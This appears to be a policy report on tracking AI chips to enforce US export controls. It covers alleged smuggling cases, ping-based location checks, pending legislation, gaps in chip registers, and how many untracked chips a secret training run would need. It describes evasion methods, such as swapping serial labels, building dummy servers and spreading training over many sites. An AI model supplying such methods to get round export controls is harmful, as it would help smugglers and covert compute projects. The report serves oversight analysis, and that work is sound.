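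Two cases make up 89 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts to about 80,000 chips. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that reached China but alleges that most of the rest went there too.

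This case also shows how smugglers can deceive an inspector who only compares labels with a list. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, described the alleged method in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. Liaw and another defendant used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number labels on real servers, then stuck them on fake server boxes. The smugglers also built dummy servers so that US officers would think the chips were still in Southeast Asia.

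The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. A chip register should show this kind of gap between imports and an on-site count, but the gap of 50,000 doesn't establish where the chips went. Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee on December 3 that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman 2026) reported that he accepted in the same hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

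Investigators can also trace chips through their buyers. C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks, analysed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 for its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). In September, C4ADS (2026) described several ways restricted chips were still reaching China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Procurement contracts are a useful independent source because neither the chip maker nor the smuggler writes them, but a buyer who wants secrecy can avoid a public tender.

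### How a chip can prove where it is

A *ping-based* check uses the time a signal takes to travel to a chip and back:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.
4. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

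The signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose a register places a chip in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a reply from it in 10 milliseconds. The chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km a millisecond, but even with a perfectly straight radio link, the chip could be at most 1,500 km away.

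One quick reply is enough to show that a chip is nearby, because slow equipment, busy networks and indirect cables can make it seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the chip has moved, and an operator can send several pings and keep the fastest reply. The check only shows where the chip is at the time, so the operator has to repeat it often enough that an owner could not ship the chips abroad and do much with them between checks.

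*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that location checks made by contacting a chip from servers at known locations are harder to fake than satellite positioning, though much less precise. IAPS expects that chip makers could add these checks cheaply through software, and that a central chip registry would make them more useful. The servers need a record of which chips to contact and where those chips are supposed to be.

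Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared pings with other ways of locating chips. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and visits by inspectors met all four conditions. Video inspections, posting chips to an inspector, and inventory software were not secure enough. The team then simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling. Pings always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections, but Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results.

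Pings can locate a chip only roughly. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light in fibre, that corresponds to a timing error of a third of a millisecond. This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city, so a register that lists chips by building still requires site visits.

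The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed a ping, because they had no chip with the right key. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting a real chip's key, but that takes far more skill than moving a label.

Most smugglers would probably just disconnect the chip, so the operator has to decide how to treat chips that don't respond. Suppose a register covers a million chips, and smugglers have taken 20,000 of them and disconnected them all. If 3 percent of the other chips also don't respond, because they are broken, switched off or on a private network, that adds 29,400 chips that were never smuggled. Only about 40 percent of the unresponsive chips would then be smuggled ones. A list of them would be very useful to investigators, but a missing response would be weak evidence for fining a chip's owner.

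Pings also cannot reach chips that are boxed up in storage. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

A chip's location doesn't show whether anyone has broken export rules. The US government has allowed some H200 sales to China, so an H200 in Shanghai may be there legally. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, because US rules generally permitted such rentals.

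### What the law and Nvidia require

The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is one of three export-control bills that lawmakers plan to attach to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first backed the three bills on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of December 5 it had not passed this one.

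The Chip Security Act might not lead to pings. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Pings and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify, and the department would choose the mechanism. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted certificates from American companies that keep secure control of their chips abroad.

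Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or prepare dummies, which is why arms inspectors arrive at short notice. A register based on the Act would also be incomplete, because the Act's wording doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad that never change hands or cross another border.

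In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

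Nvidia went further on November 30, when it announced that *neoclouds* outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) would have to use its free software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). It already covers more than 100,000 chips, which shows that the method can work on a large fleet, but that is only about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

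US authorities have hidden location devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden device can expose a smuggling route, but it follows the package rather than the chip, so it doesn't help once someone unpacks the server. The Commerce Department also has new rules on remote access to AI servers, which Martin reports will affect Malaysia and Singapore in particular. Those rules address who is using the chips, which location checks don't show.

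### What makes a chip register less complete

Many chips pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach their user, as Feldgoise told Tavenner. At each sale, someone could divert the chips, or an honest seller could fail to report the transfer by mistake. If sellers report 95 percent of transfers correctly and a chip changes hands four times, the probability that the register records every transfer correctly is 0.95^4, or 81 percent. Checking the first installation doesn't solve this. Nvidia had to inspect the site for one order of 2,400 chips because the order was so large, yet Epoch AI counts those chips among the diverted ones.

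Owners can easily explain missing AI chips by saying they failed or were scrapped. If 5 percent of the world's 20.2 million chips went out of service in a year, the register would lose about a million entries for legitimate reasons. If one scrapping report in 30 were false, about 34,000 working chips would also disappear from the register.

Chips sold before tracking began are a longer-lasting problem. Suppose the number of chips in use doubles every year and makers register every new chip from a certain day. Unregistered chips would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three, but a secret project could still use any of the 20 million old chips that had not broken. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can add older chips to the register if their owners install it, which the owners of smuggled chips will not do.

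Huawei designs its own Ascend AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC manufactures some of them. Neither company has any reason to install American tracking software. The decision to let China buy H200s doesn't seem to have slowed its efforts to replace American technology, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026). Chip factories outside China are another weak point, because a banned company could place orders through a front company. C4ADS counts the unsettled rules on how these factories must screen customers as a gap in current controls. An American register might therefore locate nearly every Nvidia chip and still miss a growing part of China's computing power. Covering that part would require an agreement that China had joined.

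### How many missing chips would matter

The number of chips that can safely go missing depends on what someone could do with them. Like the earlier illustration of compute accounting, the table assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly comparable to an H100.

| Secret use | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Running one copy of a one-terabyte model | About 8 |
| Training with 10^26 operations in a year | About 7,900 |
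| Training with 10^26 operations in 90 days | About 32,000 |
| Training with 10^27 operations in 90 days | About 320,000 |

A register that was 99 percent complete would be far better than most of the lists that auditors have tested, but it would still miss 202,000 of the 20.2 million chips. That is six times the number needed for the 90-day run at 10^26 operations. The low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is nine times the number needed for that run.

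Missing chips are less dangerous when many owners hold a few each. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. Someone collecting 32,000 chips for a training run in lots of 300 would need more than 100 orders, and each one could lead investigators to the buyer. The Super Micro scheme, if the allegations are true, diverted enough chips for a training run of that size through a single front company. A regulator should therefore worry more about large clusters of missing chips than about the overall error rate.

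The owner would also have to make the chips work together. Developers have usually trained large models in one place because the chips must keep exchanging results. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each site has to send two bytes per parameter after every training step. Sending those two terabytes takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. If the calculation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips spend 94 percent of their time waiting.

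Developers can avoid most of this delay by exchanging results less often. If each site trains alone for 500 steps before combining results with the others, it calculates for 5,000 seconds and waits for 160, so it loses only about 3 percent of its time. However, the sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, and the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computing. If that loss is 20 percent, a cheat can make up for it with a quarter more chips. The loss would have to be several times larger before scattering the chips became impractical for a state with plenty of hardware.

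Some training work hardly needs a fast connection between sites. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Separate sites can produce the attempts and send back only text. A rule based on the assumption that every large model comes from a large cluster will therefore become less reliable as developers use more of their computing power for this kind of training.

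Scattering the chips also makes them harder to detect. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 32,000 chips in one building use about 45 megawatts. That building needs a large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph during installation. Divided among 32 sites, the same chips use 1.4 megawatts per site, comparable to a large hospital, and could fit into ordinary warehouses. The 32 sites would still appear in electricity records, but many factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency miners use as much power, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as delivery records, to identify the sites with AI chips.

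Whether a chip register can stand in for a register of models therefore depends on which models the authorities care about. For training runs that need hundreds of thousands of chips, a register with a few percent of errors could be good enough if it includes the chips China produces itself and inspectors look for large groups of missing chips. For runs of 10^26 operations, the register would have to be several times more complete than smuggling has so far allowed. It can't replace a list of deployments or stolen copies, because anyone who has the weights needs only about eight chips to run them.
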